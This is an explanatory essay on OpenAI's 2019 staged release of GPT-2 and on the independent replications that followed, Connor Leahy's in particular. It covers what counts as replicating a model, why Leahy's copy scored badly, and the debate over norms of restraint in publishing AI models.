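# The 2019 replications of GPT-2 and the limits of one lab withholding a model

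## What OpenAI withheld in 2019 and when it released it

GPT-2 is a language model, a program that writes text by predicting one word after another. OpenAI, an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco, announced it on 14 February 2019 but withheld the full-size version, fearing that people would use it to produce deceptive or abusive text in bulk. Withholding a model was unusual in the field. Over the next nine months the company published GPT-2 in four sizes, from smallest to largest, releasing the full one on 5 November. By then other people had built the same model. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, trained a copy and chose not to publish it, while Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two recent master's graduates of Brown University, trained another and published it. The episode is an early test of how much one developer can achieve by withholding a model that others can build.

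### Language models, weights and perplexity

Given any stretch of text, a language model computes how likely each possible next word is. (GPT-2 in fact works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list of 50,257, but "word" is close enough here.) To write, a computer picks one of the likelier words, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the result. Multiplying the probabilities of successive words gives the probability of a whole passage, which Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, OpenAI's paper on GPT-2, set out as

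$$p(x) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(s_i \mid s_1, \dots, s_{i-1})$$

where $x$ is the passage and $s_i$ is its $i$-th word.

The model calculates these probabilities using a great many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Before training, the parameters are more or less random, and so are the predictions. During training, a computer works through an enormous body of text, compares each prediction with the word that actually comes next, and adjusts the parameters slightly to make that word more likely. The final values are the model's weights. They are stored in an ordinary file, and anyone who has it can run the model or fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on text they choose. OpenAI did this with Amazon reviews and got a version that could write reviews for a given product category and star rating. A developer that withholds the weights can still release them later, but it can't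 recall them once thousands of people have downloaded the file.

Researchers score language models by perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Suppose a model gives the four words of a sentence probabilities of 1/2, 1/5, 1/10 and 1/100. The product is 1/10,000. Its fourth root, 1/10, is the typical probability per word, and perplexity is the reciprocal of that, 10. The model did about as well on this sentence as someone guessing among 10 equally likely words. For a passage $x$ of $n$ words, perplexity is $p(x)^{-1/n}$, where $p(x)$ is the product of the word probabilities. Lower perplexity is better, and one badly predicted word can raise it a lot. If the model had given the last word a probability of 1/10,000, the perplexity would have been about 32.

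OpenAI trained GPT-2 in four sizes on the same text. Radford and colleagues report that perplexity fell with each increase in size on two standard tests, LAMBADA and WikiText-103. LAMBADA tests whether a model can supply the last word of a passage when a person would need at least 50 tokens of context to do so. WikiText-103 consists of Wikipedia articles.

| Parameters as first stated | Parameters as corrected | Weights published | Perplexity on LAMBADA | Perplexity on WikiText-103 |
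|---|---|---|---|---|
| 117 million | 124 million | February 2019 | 35.13 | 37.50 |
| 345 million | 355 million | May 2019 | 15.60 | 26.37 |
| 762 million | 774 million | August 2019 | 10.87 | 22.05 |
| 1,542 million | 1,558 million | November 2019 | 8.63 | 17.48 |

The sizes are in two columns because OpenAI miscounted the parameters in its paper and first blog posts, according to a note in its *gpt-2* code repository. The models called "117M" and "345M" in early 2019 are the same ones later called "124M" and "355M". The largest is given as "1.5 billion" under both counts.

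On LAMBADA, the first increase in model size cuts perplexity by more than half, while the last, from 774 million parameters to the full model, cuts it by about a fifth. The full model, which OpenAI withheld longest, was the best of the four sizes, but by a smaller margin than one might expect from its parameter count.

### What came out in February and what did not

On 14 February OpenAI published the paper, the weights of the smallest model and the code for generating text with it. It withheld the training dataset, the training code and the weights of the three larger models.

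The paper still disclosed a good deal about the model and its training data. Radford and colleagues describe the full model as a 48-layer transformer, by then the standard architecture for such work, that can take into account 1,024 tokens of text at once. To build the dataset, WebText, they collected web pages that users of the discussion site Reddit had linked to, keeping only links with at least 3 "karma", roughly a score of net approval from other users. They extracted the text from 45 million links, removed duplicates and all Wikipedia pages, and ended up with slightly over 8 million documents, or 40 gigabytes of text.

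So anyone who wanted a copy had to gather similar text, write a training program and pay for the computing time, but did not have to discover anything. OpenAI also had not reached the limit of what the design could do. Radford and colleagues note that all four models still underfit WebText, meaning that their predictions on fresh text were still improving with further training.

OpenAI said that GPT-2 took a few tries to produce a good sample. About half the samples were reasonable on subjects that came up often in the data, such as Brexit or *The Lord of the Rings*, but the model could do badly on technical or obscure ones. It also sometimes wrote about fires burning under water. The worry was that people could use it to produce harmful text cheaply and in large amounts. OpenAI's February announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), listed misleading news articles,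 impersonation of real people online, abusive or faked social media posts, and automated spam and phishing. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI releases curtailed version of GPT-2 language model*, some critics called the decision to withhold the model a publicity stunt, and others objected that scientists without the means to rebuild the model could not check the results.

### What OpenAI expected withholding to achieve

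In its announcement of GPT-2, OpenAI acknowledged that some researchers had the technical capacity to reproduce its results and publish them. But it wrote that its strategy "limits the initial set of organizations who may choose to do this" and would give AI researchers more time to discuss the implications of such systems. It also conceded that the techniques behind GPT-2 are so central to AI research that nobody could control them without slowing the whole field, which helps to explain why it withheld the weights but still described the method.

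This is a modest claim, and one half can be true without the other. Very few groups might be able to copy the model, but one of them might publish within a week. Or there might be a long delay that nobody uses for anything. OpenAI also did not say how much time it hoped to gain. The only date it gave was for another public discussion of the strategy, which it promised in six months.

In MIT Technology Review's *An AI tool auto-generates fake news, bogus tweets, and plenty of gibberish*, Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, guessed that the technology would take "one or two years" to mature enough for people to use it for disinformation or propaganda. If he was right, a delay of some months would end before the serious threat arrived. The delay would then matter only if people used the time, for example to build detectors, warn the public or agree on rules.

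OpenAI also withheld the model because it wanted AI researchers to develop publication norms, meaning shared expectations about what to publish, when, and after what checks. It pointed to biotechnology and computer security as fields that had long debated such questions. OpenAI called its decision an experiment and said it was unsure the decision was right. In *Written Testimony of Jack Clark*, for his June appearance before a committee of the US House of Representatives, Clark (2019) wrote that OpenAI could not see how to gather evidence about the threat systematically or how to weigh it against the model's usefulness to science. OpenAI chose caution partly to start a conversation about norms and partly to learn about them by following one.

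The two rationales need different evidence. Whether withholding the model gained time depends on how soon somebody else had an equally capable one and what they did with it. Whether it set a norm depends on whether other developers, including the copyists, began to hold back or check their own models before publishing. An early copy by itself is little evidence either way about the norm, so a developer can fail to gain time and still set one.

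### The releases of May, August and November

The February announcement contained no timetable for the larger models. OpenAI introduced the idea of staged release in a May update, defining it as the gradual release of a family of models over time, with time after each stage to study and discuss the effects. MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) describes this as a revision of the company's stance. That seems fair, though in June testimony Clark had already presented the February release as the first stage of the strategy.

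In May the company published the 355M model and began sharing the two larger ones privately with partners in AI and security research. It also published sample texts from all four sizes, about 250,000 for each model and setting, so that outsiders could study the full model's writing without running it. OpenAI judged the risk of misuse to be higher for the 355M model than for the smallest one but substantially lower than for the full one. It said its decision was also influenced by the fact that training a system of similar capability was "well within the reach of many actors already". In February, the ability of others to copy GPT-2 had limited what withholding it could achieve, and now it was also a reason to stop withholding. The same reasoning would apply to the full model as soon as enough people could train one.

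OpenAI released the 774M model in August, at the six-month mark. By then it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and four university partners were doing research: Cornell on how readily people believe machine-written text, the Middlebury Institute of International Studies on use by extremists, Oregon on bias, and Texas at Austin on detection. In one group of readers surveyed by the Cornell researchers, 72% judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. A person had selected some of the samples to imitate how a disinformation team might work, so the result is less informative about the model's unedited output. OpenAI wrote that such results made it more cautious about releasing language models in general. It still released the 774M model, having found useful applications and no attempts at misuse, and said it planned to publish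 the full model in a few months unless a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774M model changed that plan.

The Next Web (2019) reported that OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model on 5 November. OpenAI gave several reasons, some stronger than others.

The most specific was a comparison of how credible people found text from different sizes of the model. In Cornell's survey, the full model scored 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the 774M model and 6.07 for the 355M model. The last step up in size added 0.19 points, where the previous step had added 0.65, and OpenAI said that so small a gain made it more inclined to publish. This is a reasonable measure of what the public release would add in November, but the baseline was a model that OpenAI had itself released in August. Under staged release, each stage makes the next look less risky, and a developer that only considers the increment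 could end up releasing a model it would not have released in one go. The score also does not directly measure how often a sample comes out usable, which matters at least as much as credibility to someone who wants to produce text in bulk.

OpenAI also reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had seen discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no code, documentation or actual cases. This is weaker support than it sounds, because OpenAI admitted that it could not be aware of every threat, and its evidence came mostly from the smaller models, since it had not yet published the full one. It also thought misuse would become more likely as the output of text generators became more reliable and coherent. If so, a few months without strong evidence of misuse of a less reliable model are not much of a guide to a better one, and the argument depends on the credibility scores to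 show that the two were nearly alike.

One finding, however, weighed against release. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute fine-tuned GPT-2 models on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist material and generated synthetic propaganda for each ideology. OpenAI had said in August that its partners' findings might change its plan, but this one did not. That may have been sensible, because anyone could already try the same thing with the public models.

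OpenAI said it was publishing the full model partly to help people detect its output, since it had found that detectors work better when trained on text from larger models. Its own detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, which OpenAI considered too low to rely on alone. In August it had said that a working system would need an accuracy of 99.9% or more. Small differences in error rate matter at scale, because a detector that wrongly flags 5% of human writing would flag 50,000 of every million human-written posts, while one that wrongly flags 0.1% would flag 1,000.

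OpenAI also acknowledged that motivated actors could replicate language models without any release from the original developer, and that larger models than GPT-2 had come out since August. By its own account, then, the last part of the delay was not keeping text generation on this scale out of public reach. OpenAI said it had stuck to the plan to give the developers of later, more powerful models a complete example of a staged release to learn from.

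## What counts as replicating a model, tested on Connor Leahy's copy

By August 2019 OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. How much that number means depends on how closely a copy has to match the original. Someone who claims to have replicated a language model may mean that the copy has the same architecture and size, was trained with the same recipe, gets the same scores, or would be just as useful to someone who wanted to misuse it. Leahy announced on 6 June 2019 that he had replicated the full-size GPT-2. His model had the right architecture and size, but a week later he reported that it scored far worse than the original.

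### Four meanings of "replication"

Architecture and size are the easiest things to copy, because Radford and colleagues published them, down to the width of each layer (1,600 numbers per token in the full model). But the architecture only determines how many parameters there are and how they fit together, so a model with exactly the same architecture as GPT-2 but random weights will write gibberish.

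The training recipe turns random weights into useful ones. It consists of the text, the order in which the model sees it, the rule for adjusting the parameters, the size of each adjustment and the length of training. OpenAI published only part of this. Even a full recipe may not give identical weights. *Pythia* is a family of models whose developers published their training checkpoints, and in *Learning (to reproduce Pythia 2.8b) pretraining* every attempt to retrain the 2.8-billion-parameter version deviated somewhat from the original. In practice, "the same recipe" means one close enough that the differences don't matter, and only testing the finished model can show whether they do.

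Some people judge a replication only by its scores. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher whom Willison (2026) quotes, trained a model that beat GPT-2's combined score on 22 tests. The training took about three hours and cost about $73. Karpathy used seven years of improvements in method, so his model is hardly a copy of GPT-2 in any other sense.

Equal scores do not guarantee equal usefulness, though. Thomas (2026), in *Why do OpenAI's GPT-2 weights beat mine?*, compared the smallest GPT-2 with somewhat larger models of similar design that Thomas had trained from scratch. The best of these predicted unseen web text slightly better than GPT-2, with a perplexity of about 30.5 against 33.1. Thomas then fine-tuned all the models to follow instructions and had another language model mark their answers out of 100. GPT-2 scored 26.73 and the model with the better perplexity scored 19.25. In a follow-up,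 training on twice as much text lowered perplexity to about 27.8, but the model still scored 18.75 on instructions, against 25.66 for GPT-2. A propagandist may not need a model that follows instructions, but would probably fine-tune it for some purpose, and a copy that responds less well to fine-tuning would be less useful for that.

Ben Cottier defines replication strictly in *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a Rethink Priorities study of how models like GPT-3, GPT-2's successor, spread among developers. A replication must have an architecture identical to the original's, have been trained by its developer from random initial weights, and perform within 2% of the original on the same benchmarks. A leaked or downloaded file does not qualify, because the person who obtained it did not train the model. The definition also excludes models that perform just as well but are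 built differently, like Karpathy's, and models with the right architecture that perform clearly worse, like Leahy's.

Cottier's definition thus combines architecture with scores. It does not require the same training text or method of adjusting the parameters, and it has no condition about misuse. The definition suits Cottier's purpose, which was partly to separate deliberate copying from ordinary research that happens to produce an equally good model. It is less suited to judging whether withholding a model protects anyone, since a spammer gains just as much from an equally good model with a different number of layers. Cottier also calls the 2% threshold "somewhat arbitrary".

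### How Leahy built his model

Leahy was a computer science undergraduate who had taught himself machine learning in his free time. Leahy (2019) wrote in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* that he had never used a transformer or a TPU, Google's chip for training neural networks, before this project. He wrote his program in Google's TensorFlow software, which he had used before but had almost entirely forgotten.

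To collect training text, Leahy took a ready-made list of web pages that Reddit users had linked to, downloaded archives of those pages and ran a program that extracts the article from the surrounding menus and advertisements. He then converted the articles into tokens and stored the files where Google's chips could read them. He put the cost of this stage at about €500 in *GPT2*, the public code repository he published as ConnorJL.

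Next he wrote the training program, following OpenAI's paper as closely as he could. He spent much of his time on problems unrelated to language models. For example, according to Google's documentation, he could chain several TPUs together by passing their names to a certain function. He got his program working on one TPU, but it crashed on two. After hours of looking for his own mistake, he read the function's source code and found that nobody had written that feature yet. The workaround was to use a "pod", a large block of TPUs that Google had already wired together.

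Google lent Leahy the pods through its TensorFlow Research Cloud programme, which gave researchers free computing. He says that whenever he ran short he told the team, and they usually gave him more without a formal application or any check of his qualifications. He first trained two smaller models for a week each, a copy of the smallest GPT-2 on a single TPU and a model slightly larger than the 355M one on a v2-256 pod. He trained the full-size model on a v3-512 pod, which he describes as more powerful than the machine OpenAI had used. That run also took around a week, with interruptions because Google could take the pod back at any time.

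Leahy estimated that he had worked about 200 hours on the project, mostly in April and May 2019, and spent €600 to €800 of his own money. That sum understates the cost of such a model because Google gave him free use of its chips. Willison quotes Karpathy's estimate that OpenAI's original run cost about $43,000 in 2019 prices for a week of computing. Leahy had a bigger machine for about as long, so Google's gift was probably worth tens of thousands of dollars. OpenAI had hoped to limit the number of organisations able to copy GPT-2, but that number therefore depended partly on how freely Google gave out access to its chips.

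### Where his method differed from OpenAI's

Leahy listed the differences he knew of. The clearest was the optimiser, the rule that turns the model's prediction errors into adjustments of its parameters. Leahy assumed that OpenAI had used Adam, a standard choice. At each training step, the software computes a gradient for every parameter, a number that indicates how a small change in that parameter would affect the error. Adam keeps two running averages per parameter, one of recent gradients and one of their squares, and uses them to adjust each parameter by a suitable amount. With 1,558 million parameters, the averages take up about 12.5 gigabytes at the usual 4 bytes per number, on top of 6.2 gigabytes for the parameters themselves.

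Leahy could not fit this into a TPU's memory, even when he stored the numbers at half the usual precision, so he used another optimiser, Adafactor. It saves memory by storing only a summary of the squared gradients. For a table of parameters, it keeps one running total $r_i$ for each row and one running total $c_j$ for each column, and estimates the value for the parameter in row $i$ and column $j$ as

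$$v_{ij} \approx \frac{r_i \, c_j}{\sum_k r_k}$$

where the sum in the denominator runs over all the rows. A table of 1,600 by 6,400 parameters, a common size inside the full GPT-2, then needs 8,000 stored numbers where Adam would need 10.24 million. With the default settings in Leahy's code, Adafactor also does without the other average, the one of the gradients themselves. People have trained good models with Adafactor, so the choice was not a blunder. But a learning rate that suits Adam can be a poor one for Adafactor, and Leahy had no published value for either.

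The learning rate controls how much each training step changes the model. If it is too high, training becomes unstable, and if it is too low, the model learns slowly and computing is wasted. Developers usually raise the rate over the first steps and then lower it gradually, and this schedule matters too. Radford and colleagues say only that they "manually tuned" each model's learning rate for the best perplexity on a 5% sample of WebText that they had set aside. They give no values, so Leahy had to guess. By default, his code raised the rate to 0.00025 over 2,000 steps and then lowered it slowly.

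He also had to guess at dropout, which switches off a random share of the model's internal signals at each training step so that the model doesn't rely too heavily on any of them. His code switched off 10% by default. Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025), in *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining*, state that GPT-2 also used 10%, in which case Leahy guessed right. They also trained models of 160 million and 1.4 billion parameters, showing them each text once, and found that dropout made their predictions worse. A wrong guess would probably have done only modest damage. When Thomas trained otherwise similar small models, the perplexities were about 32.4 with dropout and 30.6 without, a difference of 6%.

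The training text differed in several ways. OpenAI had extracted articles with two programs, Dragnet and Newspaper, while Leahy used only Newspaper, and his links were more recent. Short articles also have to be joined to fill the 1,024 tokens that the model processes at once, and OpenAI's paper does not explain how the lab did this. Leahy guessed that it had put a marker between texts. He also added a method he called "longbiased", in which, 70% of the time, his program drew only on texts of at least 512 tokens. His model therefore trained on more long articles than a plain sample of the web would have provided. This may have hurt its results on tests made of short passages, but he did not train a model without this bias for comparison.

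OpenAI's paper also did not state how long the model was trained. Thomas estimated from another replicator's notes that OpenAI might have made about 42 passes through WebText, but called the numbers shaky. At the paper's batch size of 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens, that would be roughly 800,000 parameter updates.

It is hard to say which of these differences made Leahy's model worse. Most look too small to ruin a model on their own. The learning rate is a more likely cause, especially combined with a different optimiser, and so is a programming error that Leahy never found.

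### A first evaluation that hid the problem

In *A junior student cracked an incredible AI model on his own*, Wen reports Leahy's first reasons for saying he had replicated GPT-2. His model was the same size as the original, used similar training data and computing resources, and produced output of similar quality. Only output quality is about how well the model works, and he had not measured it properly.

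In *Addendum*, posted on 13 June, Leahy (2019) admitted that his code for calculating scores was faulty and that he had used measures whose mathematics he did not understand. He also said that the samples he had published came from a version of the model about halfway through training, and that he had let training and test data mix. In his technical post a week earlier, he had written that he saw little reason to keep the two apart and had trained on all the long texts he had. A model tested on text from its own training can partly recall it, so its score is a poor measure of how it handles new text. Leahy explained that he "got cold feet" on realising what he might have made, and announced it without taking the time to check.

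Leahy might have learned sooner that the model was falling behind if he had been able to evaluate it during training. According to the notes in his repository, the evaluation part of the program did not work on TPU pods, and users had to switch it off there. He therefore probably had no regular measurement of the model on text it had not been trained on during the week of the big run.

OpenAI helped Leahy correct the scores. The table compares them with GPT-2's on three tests. WikiText-2 is a smaller collection of Wikipedia articles than WikiText-103, and PTB, the Penn Treebank, is newspaper text.

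| Test | Full GPT-2, in OpenAI's paper | Full GPT-2, in Leahy's addendum | Leahy's model | Smallest GPT-2, in OpenAI's paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText-2 | 18.34 | 18.67 | 43.79 | 29.41 |
| LAMBADA | 8.63 | 8.63 | 109.47 | 35.13 |
| PTB | 35.76 | 36.51 | 202.29 | 65.85 |

On WikiText-2, GPT-2 did about as well as someone guessing among 19 equally likely words, and Leahy's model as someone guessing among 44. The gap is widest on LAMBADA, the last-word test, where GPT-2 typically gave the right word a probability of about 12% and Leahy's model gave it less than 1%. Although his model had more than 12 times as many parameters as the smallest GPT-2, which anyone could download, it did worse on all three tests. On LAMBADA, it also did worse than the best pre-GPT-2 model, which had a perplexity of 99.8.

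The two columns for the full GPT-2 differ slightly, and Leahy does not explain why. Small choices in preparing the test text can have this effect. These datasets contain oddities such as detached punctuation and a marker in place of rare words, and Radford and colleagues found that cleaning up what they could improved GPT-2's perplexity by 2.5 to 5 points. On PTB the two figures for GPT-2 differ by 2.1%, which narrowly fails a literal reading of Cottier's threshold even though both figures are for the same model. Cottier applied the threshold to accuracy, where it is more sensible. Differences of a few points are too small to explain why Leahy's copy scored 202 where the original scored about 36.

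Perplexity still leaves some doubt about how badly the model wrote. On PTB, Leahy's model typically gave the correct word about 5.5 times less probability than GPT-2 did. It may have been moderately worse on every word, or it may have been just as good on three words out of four and given the fourth about a thousandth of the probability that GPT-2 did, for instance because it handled odd punctuation badly. The second kind of model might write decent prose, since text generators usually pick only from the most likely words. This may be why the samples had initially looked good enough to Leahy. After the correction, however, he judged his model to be less dangerous at generating text than even the smallest GPT-2, and the scores are consistent with that.

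### Was the model easy to fix, or useful as a shortcut?

In the addendum, Leahy said he believed he had found the quirks that held the model back and that they were "easy to fix". If he was right, the model was more important than its scores suggest. He said he was tempted to continue but would hold off.

In the notes in his repository, however, Leahy wrote that he had been unable to reach GPT-2's full performance with the code, did not know why, and had not been able to track down a bug. He also mentions his decision not to publish the model, so this version of the notes is no older than the addendum. He may have tried the fixes without success, or he may have been thinking of settings in the addendum and programming errors in the notes. Either way, he never reported a repaired model. To confirm a likely cause, he would have had to train the model again, and each full-size attempt meant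 another week on a pod that Google was under no obligation to lend him.

Leahy also claimed that his model could serve as a "shortcut", because someone could train his weights further and get a strong 1.5-billion-parameter model with less computing than training from scratch would take. This is possible in principle, since fine-tuning works by the same logic. But language models improve fastest at the beginning of training, and a well-configured run would probably have passed Leahy's scores early on, so starting from his weights would have saved only a small part of the total computing. If bad settings had left the weights in a poor state, the saving might have been even smaller. Thomas's experiments are another reason for caution, because models that predicted text better than GPT-2 turned out to be worse starting points for fine-tuning.

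Leahy cautiously predicted that releasing the model would have a "non-zero" effect, which is probably right, but the effect was likely to be small. For generating text in June 2019, OpenAI's own 355M model was a better choice. It had been out since May and scored 22.76, 15.60 and 47.33 on the same three tests. Anyone who wanted to build a full-size model could already use Leahy's code and data-collection instructions, which probably saved more work than his weights would have.

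### How hard was GPT-2 to copy?

Leahy's one failed attempt is poor evidence that GPT-2 was hard to reproduce, or that OpenAI had more time than it feared. He was a beginner working alone, he reported a single run at full size, and he stopped a week after announcing it, for reasons that were mostly not technical. A more experienced team would have started with small models and compared them with the smallest GPT-2, whose weights and scores OpenAI had published, before starting a large run. Leahy's small copy was weaker than OpenAI's, which he put down to less training, and he went ahead with the large run anyway.

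Inexperience cannot be the whole explanation either. In *OpenGPT-2*, their account of the Brown University copy, Gokaslan and Cohen also say they had no background in language modelling, yet they report replicating many of the results in OpenAI's paper.

Leahy had the architecture, a similar body of text and at least as much computing power as OpenAI, but his copy still fell short, which suggests that the details OpenAI left out mattered. Missing details slow a copyist down more when the copyist can make only a few attempts. Cottier estimates that publishing every training setting of a model like GPT-3 saves about 8% of the computing needed to replicate it, with a plausible range of 1% to 20%. If GPT-2 was similar, secrecy about the settings was a minor obstacle for a company that could run its own tests. A single bad guess could spoil the whole attempt for a student with one week on a borrowed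 pod.

OpenAI could not have counted on that. For a week in June, Leahy himself believed he had a working copy of the model, and he had publicly said he would release it on 1 July unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to.

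## Why Leahy decided not to publish

On 6 June 2019, along with his technical post, Leahy published *GPT2, Counting Consciousness and the Curious Hacker*, an 11,000-word essay defending the release of his copy of GPT-2, and asked anyone who disagreed to contact him and argue. A week later, in *The Hacker Learns to Trust*, he announced that he would not release it. He had not changed his mind much about GPT-2, but he now thought that publishing even a harmless copy would set a bad example and make it harder for researchers to hold back a dangerous model later.

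### His case for publishing

Leahy mainly argued that the problem OpenAI feared already existed before GPT-2. People already struggled to tell which texts and accounts online they could trust, and a text generator was one more tool for exploiting that weakness. If the tool became common, society might deal with the weakness sooner. EleutherAI, a research group Leahy co-founded, later cited his writing on this in *Why Release a Large Language Model*, which calls language models a "Photoshop for text" and adds that banning Photoshop was not the answer to faked pictures. Leahy also doubted that automatic detectors would solve the problem, since people would then have to trust the detector instead of their own judgement.

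This argument supports publishing some text generator more than it supports publishing the full-size GPT-2. By June, OpenAI's own releases had shown the public that machines could write plausible fakes. Leahy could have replied that a bigger model that would teach people little would also do little harm.

Leahy also thought the model was easy to copy. According to Shevlane's Oxford dissertation, *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, which draws on interviews with many of the people involved, Leahy believed that most people who had studied AI as undergraduates could have done the same, given the computing power. He estimated that the code OpenAI had published was about 80% of what he needed.

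Some of Leahy's reasons were more personal. He assumed that OpenAI was hoarding the model out of corporate greed, and he described himself as a "curious hacker" who was drawn to whatever is off limits. He told Shevlane that OpenAI had turned GPT-2 into a myth, which made it much cooler to copy. If others felt the same way, announcing that a model is too dangerous to publish will lead some people to copy it. Leahy thought the mystique would have put off established researchers, so the announcement may have affected who tried to copy GPT-2 more than how many people tried.

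### Two conversations

Leahy emailed OpenAI when he posted, and by the next day he was on a Skype call of about an hour with Jack Clark and with Alec Radford and Jeff Wu, who co-wrote the GPT-2 paper. According to Shevlane, Clark went into more detail about possible misuse than OpenAI's announcement had, and mentioned Russian disinformation on social media during the annexation of Crimea. Leahy also learned that OpenAI had debated its decision internally much more than he had realised, and he stopped thinking of it as a faceless giant. He came away more worried about the model, but he still meant to publish it.

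Leahy then talked to Buck Shlegeris, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, which studies how to build superintelligent AI safely. Shlegeris said he didn't expect the direct effects of a release to be very bad. He thought a program that made it easier to produce "babbling text" was a small danger compared with the far more powerful systems of the future. He worried that the companies building those systems would rush to release them before being confident they were safe. He saw the staged release of GPT-2 as an early step towards making caution normal, and so worth supporting even if GPT-2 itself was harmless.

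Leahy agreed immediately. He thought there was a small chance that GPT-2 would become a case study in how AI researchers set norms, and he didn't want to be the "famous case" of the first person to go against one.

Clark had tried to change Leahy's estimate of the harm just after Leahy published a very long essay on the subject. Shlegeris's argument didn't require Leahy to change that estimate, which is probably why it succeeded where Clark's had failed. Leahy wrote in *The Hacker Learns to Trust* that some of his beliefs had weakened but that he still stood by most of what he had said. An argument from precedent can persuade people who think a particular model is harmless, which is useful in a field where researchers disagree so much about harm. But the same argument can be used to defend deferring to almost any concern, including a silly one.

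### The argument for restraint as precedent

Put in steps, the argument that moved Leahy runs roughly like this:

1. One day, somebody will build an AI model that is truly dangerous to publish.
2. Researchers need to have norms of caution in place before that happens.
3. Norms form through earlier cases, including cases where little is at stake.
4. Publishing what another group has held back for safety reasons weakens the norm.
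5. So Leahy should hold back his copy, even if GPT-2 is harmless.

Among people who worry about AI, the least controversial step in Leahy's argument is the prediction that a dangerous model will come one day, and Leahy did not need to say when. *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024) quotes an essay by Clark, by then at the AI company Anthropic, that compares such warnings to bets on a financial market, where someone can be right about what will happen but wrong about when. Willison adds that by 2024, training a model of GPT-2's class cost around $20, and much larger models were openly available. Being early does not refute Leahy's argument, because a norm has to be in place before the danger arrives. But the longer the danger takes to arrive, the more harmless models researchers will have been cautious about, and the harder it may be to keep them cautious.

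Leahy argued that a norm against publishing dangerous models has to exist before someone builds one, because researchers and companies are under pressure to be first, and careers and market share can depend on it. Someone who has just built a dangerous and valuable model is badly placed to invent a rule against publishing it. This seems right, but norms are not the only way to restrain such a person. Shevlane points out that large companies review papers internally and can block them, while universities have little power of that kind. A law could also restrain them, and so could the owner of the hardware. Leahy had basically given up on the full-size model before Google offered him a pod.

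Norms matter most where other controls are missing. A student working alone has no review board, and Shevlane asks whether a scheme like staged release can cover every computer science student in the world. Leahy was therefore setting an example for the people who are hardest to reach in any other way. But he could not make them follow it, and a norm that most students follow does not help much if one who ignores it can publish the weights.

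Low-stakes cases can help a norm form, because holding back is easier when there is little to lose and a few public examples can teach people that it is respectable. But they are weak evidence of how developers will behave when more is at stake. Leahy gave up some attention and the pleasure of releasing a cool project, while a company that holds back its best model may be giving up revenue or its lead over a competitor. Better evidence for the precedent would be a developer that later withheld something valuable and cited GPT-2 as part of the reason.

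### Does publishing a copy break the norm?

The step I find least secure in outline is easy to miss, because Leahy was really talking about two norms.

The norm Leahy described to Shevlane concerns how people treat a researcher who says that a new model might be dangerous and asks for time. He said that others currently make fun of that person and ought to offer help instead. This norm does not forbid anyone from publishing their own model, so a colleague could respect OpenAI's caution and still release a copy.

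If rivals publish while a cautious developer waits, that developer loses credit or customers, even if everyone is polite about it, and will probably wait less the next time. This pressure to be first is a plausible account of a race between companies, but it fits GPT-2 poorly. OpenAI had already published its paper and received the credit, which a student's copy would not have taken away. The copy could only have shortened the delay OpenAI wanted, and Leahy did not think that delay was protecting anybody from much.

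Leahy could still argue that publicly defying OpenAI would have made the next developer expect defiance too, and so see less point in withholding a model. That seems to be the best support for his conclusion, but it depends on publicity. His post attracted plenty, including responses from cryptocurrency enthusiasts and a Spanish website about motherhood. A student who quietly uploaded the same file would have done less to weaken the norm of withholding, though the model might have harmed people just as much.

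### Mistaken concerns, and who may raise them

Leahy was deferring to a concern he believed was mistaken. Whether such deference strengthens a norm or discredits it depends partly on how often the concerns are right. Suppose that one in 50 is, and that each leads to a delay of nine months, about as long as OpenAI held back the full GPT-2. Researchers who always deferred would accept 49 needless delays, or about 37 years of waiting in total, to postpone one harmful release. That would be worthwhile if the release would have helped someone cause a catastrophe, but not if it would have led to a bit more spam. People might also stop listening after a dozen false alarms.

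But if researchers defer only to concerns they share, they are just following their own judgement, as they would without a norm. Having a norm means sometimes deferring to mistaken concerns.

When developers defer to a concern they doubt and keep quiet, a mistaken concern can look like a consensus. Leahy made this less likely by saying openly that he still disagreed. AI21, an Israeli company, did something similar when it held back a model like GPT-2 but said, in a statement Shevlane quotes, that people were overemphasising the risk of fake news. Putting such doubts on record makes it possible to check later who was right. Leahy also wanted to give researchers time rather than a permanent veto. A developer that waits, studies the risk, reports what it found and then publishes gives others little cause to resent the delay, even if the risk turns out to be small.

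Leahy's argument leaves open who is entitled to raise a concern and expect others to hold back. Developers might raise one for their own benefit. Shevlane observes that warning that a model is dangerous is hard to separate from claiming credit for it, because a new and powerful capability is grounds for both. If others hold back, the first developer could also gain a temporary monopoly. EleutherAI later made a similar complaint, writing that large corporations give up little by keeping their models behind a commercial service and saying that they have contributed to safety.

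A reasonable rule might be that a developer earns deference by giving reasons that others can examine, letting some outsiders study the model, and saying when it will reconsider. OpenAI did fairly well on this in June 2019. It had published its reasons and begun sharing the larger models with partners, but it had set no date for the full model, and Leahy heard some of the more detailed reasons only in a private call. That call also helped convince Leahy, a student, that the people at OpenAI were sincere, but a policy team can't have an hour-long conversation with everyone who might copy its model.

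### Was it the argument that moved him?

On an online forum whose members often discuss AI risk, the person who started a discussion of Leahy's reversal praised him for explaining his plan and listening to critics before acting, but others were less impressed.

One commenter called the decision not to publish purely symbolic, because the model was worse than the smallest GPT-2 and releasing it would have had no effect. Leahy largely agreed. In a comment under his own essay, he called the decision mostly symbolic and said it was meant to signal good-faith cooperation, since somebody would one day succeed where he had failed. He added that learning of the failure had at first made him more inclined to release the model, because most of the safety worries no longer applied. In his addendum, he wrote that publishing would undermine his message "either way".

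Leahy argued that he was setting an example, so the fact that the act was symbolic is not a strong objection. A more serious one is that the example was easy to set. When he made his final decision, he knew that his model was poor, and OpenAI had already published a better one. His restraint was also only partial, since he left his training code up after the reversal and had already published his two smaller models. He noted that one of these was technically the largest GPT-2 model the public could download at that point.

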